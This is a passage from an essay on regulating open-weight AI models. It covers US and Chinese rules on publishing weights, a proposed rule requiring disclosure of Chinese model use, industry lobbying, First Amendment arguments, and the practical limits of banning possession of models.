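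Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. This would help a tenant or a small business more than a weak model on a laptop would. But they would have to rely on the government to give its opponents that access, which Timothy May would not have trusted it to do.

### Rules on publishing weights

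The United States has several times considered restricting the publication of model weights but has so far chosen not to. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, reported that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It recommended that the government collect evidence, monitor the risks and be ready to act.

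In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models to much of the world, but exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to guarding a factory while its blueprints are online. A company might need a licence to send its weights to one foreign data centre, but not to publish them online. Export law generally doesn't restrict published information, and licensing makes little sense once a file is public, but neither point explains why the first publication should be exempt. The Commerce Department began withdrawing the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it.

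Controls on hosted models have gone further. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the June order against Anthropic was an export control that required a licence for access by any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints.

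In July 2026 CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the Trump administration was also choosing which organisations could use the newest closed models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American open-weight models are exempt from the government's voluntary safety review of frontier models. The White House had no plans to publish the framework for that review.

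The government thus exempts open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released, while supervising most closely the models that companies could still withdraw. One explanation is that it wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones. This is hard to defend as a safety policy, and it gives customers who dislike government control a good reason to switch to open models.

China may restrict publication more than the United States does. Cheung and Wang say that Beijing is moving towards a three-tier system in which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside the country. Because so many of the best personal models come from Chinese companies, Beijing could reduce the supply without searching computers abroad. Chinese citizens would still depend on what those companies had already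 published, unless developers in another country filled the gap.

### Hosting and the disclosure plan

A government can easily order a well-known site to delete a particular file, but it is harder to decide what counts as the same model. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen. A government that ordered Qwen removed would have to specify whether the order covered all of these, including a small version trained to sort medical records. An altered copy no longer has the original's digital fingerprint, so the site would have to compare the weights directly or trust users to label their models honestly.

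Companies that rent out access to open models can monitor how customers use them, unlike sites that only share the files. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms that provide access are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. Rules for these companies could restore some of the monitoring that is lost when a developer publishes a model's weights, but only for people who rent access. The rules would also give dissidents and criminals more reason to run models at home.

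Officials have also discussed discouraging business use without banning it. In November 2026 three people told Reuters about a plan to make American companies state on their websites whether they use Chinese AI models. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the idea, but its prospects were unclear, according to the Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The report's main example is Airbnb, whose customer-service agent uses Qwen. Airbnb replied that it mostly uses American models and runs the few Chinese ones through approved American providers.

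The plan would be cheap, but compliance would be hard to check. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a report by two House committees on how companies use Chinese models. The committees found that 60 per cent of American token requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. They warned that such figures might "drastically understate" total use, since a company that runs a model on its own machines leaves no billing record. An inspector would have to search the company's servers or find an employee willing to talk.

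A disclosure rule would also need to specify when a model built on a foreign one counts as foreign. The coding company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, so its customers might have to disclose using a Chinese model they had never heard of. Such a rule would also embarrass the government, because one of its own websites has used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

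David Friedberg attacked this plan on the *All-In* podcast, calling such efforts "the path of tyranny". He pointed to the Apache web server and Android as open software that had kept the internet open. According to Freedom Bunker, his co-host Chamath Palihapitiya thought the notices would accomplish nothing, since nobody would read them and no company would give up a cheaper model to avoid posting one.

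Palihapitiya is probably closer to the truth about this plan, because a notice on Airbnb's website doesn't stop anyone from running a model on their own laptop. Friedberg's fear about where such rules might lead is reasonable, but the controls on hosted models are better evidence for it. An official who can decide which companies may use the best AI, under a framework the public can't read, has the kind of power he was warning about.

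### The dispute in Washington

Microsoft organised the July letter to try to head off restrictions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and Google and OpenAI soon joined, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier AI company to refuse. The signatories of the version Microsoft published in August also include Ollama, Venice, OpenClaw, Nous Research and Prime Intellect, whose products appeal to people who want personal models. Palantir, which most cypherpunks would consider an unlikely ally, signed too.

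The letter asks the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions", but it doesn't define "premature". The signatories want protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms", which is sensible for fraud or bad software but a poor rule for harms that nobody can undo. Amodei's tests would check for such dangers before release, but could block a model that would never have hurt anyone.

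Few in either camp publicly support outright bans. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that banning Chinese models would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months, and Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) repeats this. The claim is hard to assess because the source was anonymous and two of the leading companies signed the letter within days.

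In July, Uren thought the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it. Zhou (2026) says in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that it had not done so by October and was relying instead on procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors. On 24 November a White House official said that the administration's policy had long been "strong support" for open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

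The Manhattan Institute proposes giving AI companies some relief from competition law if they regularly publish capable models. This would work only if the models were good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and of little use to anyone trying to copy the companies' best work. The institute thinks such models exist but admits that the range is narrow. The range will shrink if Chinese models improve faster than the safeguards. The proposal would also have to specify what happens when a model fails its safety evaluation. If companies kept their relief anyway, those that didn't want to publish would have little reason to make their models pass.

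Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a framework under which AI companies worth at least $1 billion would need permission from Congress to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). High-risk systems would need approval before release. Companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both.

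That last rule would weaken the large companies more than publishing weights has done, so people who worry about concentrated power might welcome it. But the charters could hurt the volunteers these people hope will compete with those companies. The framework doesn't define an AI company, so a group that trains a model over the internet can't tell whether it would need permission. Jayapal hasn't introduced the framework as a bill, though her party won both houses of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

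### Whether publishing weights is speech

Any American law against publishing weights would probably be challenged in court. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), submitted to the telecommunications agency, argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. But no court has settled whether the encryption cases' reasoning about source code also applies to weights.

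Legal writers disagree about whether the First Amendment protects open models. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that it probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Paradis thinks language models have a good claim to be "pure speech", because developers make them out of expression and use them to produce more of it. If he is right, a restriction aimed at the models would face strict scrutiny, so the government would have to show that the restriction served a compelling interest and went no further than necessary. Preventing a biological attack is certainly a compelling interest, but it would be much harder to prove that one particular model would make such an attack more likely and that a milder rule would not be enough.

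Rozenshtein doesn't think model weights are generally speech, but he makes two exceptions. The first protects people's right to use a model. He compares it to the law on video games, under which a government can't ban the sale of a game just because nobody can read the file that runs it. He adds that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights, though this wouldn't help much if someone wants privacy from the host. The second exception is for people who publish weights as a protest against AI regulation. Their protest would be speech, but the government could still restrict it if it had an important reason unrelated to silencing them and restricted no more speech than it had to.

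On either view, a law's purpose matters a great deal. A rule against models that can design a virus is much easier to defend than one against models that criticise the president. A test for "harmful" output could cover both, so a legislature that wanted its law to survive would have to name the dangers precisely, as Amodei does.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, advises building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to decide. Unlike the rules Bernstein challenged, a licensing law for weights could give developers a clear standard, a firm deadline and court review. It would be slower and more expensive to run, but officials would find it harder to block a model for its politics.

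A victory in court would protect open models less than some advocates hope, because the First Amendment restrains only American governments. Hugging Face could still refuse to host a model, and the Chinese government could still forbid Alibaba to publish one.

### What a ban on possession would require

Governments already make it a crime to possess some digital files, including child sexual abuse images. Police find offenders through websites, payment records, informants and devices seized in other investigations, without searching every computer. A ban on possessing a model could work the same way. It would catch some people, frighten many hobbyists into deleting their copies, and make it hard for anyone to run a public site for uncensored models.

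Police enforcing such a ban would find few of the people it was most meant to stop. Buterin's model would fit on a cheap memory stick, and someone who never posts about it, pays for it or connects it to the internet leaves the police little to find. To stop her before she does any harm, the government would have to search her computer without already suspecting her.

A government could make every computer scan its own files and report forbidden ones. If a country had 100 million computers with 100,000 files each, and the scanner wrongly reported one file in a million, it would produce ten million false alarms. Matching exact fingerprints would avoid nearly all of them, but it would miss a copy whose owner had changed a single weight. The scanner could instead check only very large files, but people could evade it by splitting their models into small pieces or encrypting the disk. A scanner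 that blocked encryption would also stop people from protecting their medical records and private letters.

Monitoring downloads wouldn't help governments much, because a model sent over an encrypted connection looks like any other large file, and people can pass copies by hand. Monitoring electricity use wouldn't help much either, because a laptop running a model to write an email needs no more power than one running a video game.

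A government could instead require new processors to run only approved models. This would have the same flaw as the Clipper chip, which is that alternatives would remain available. Older computers would still work, and people could buy unrestricted ones abroad. The processor would also have to distinguish forbidden models from other computation, such as rendering a film or forecasting the weather. The surest way to do this is to refuse every program that the government hasn't approved, which would turn a law about AI models into a licensing system for software.
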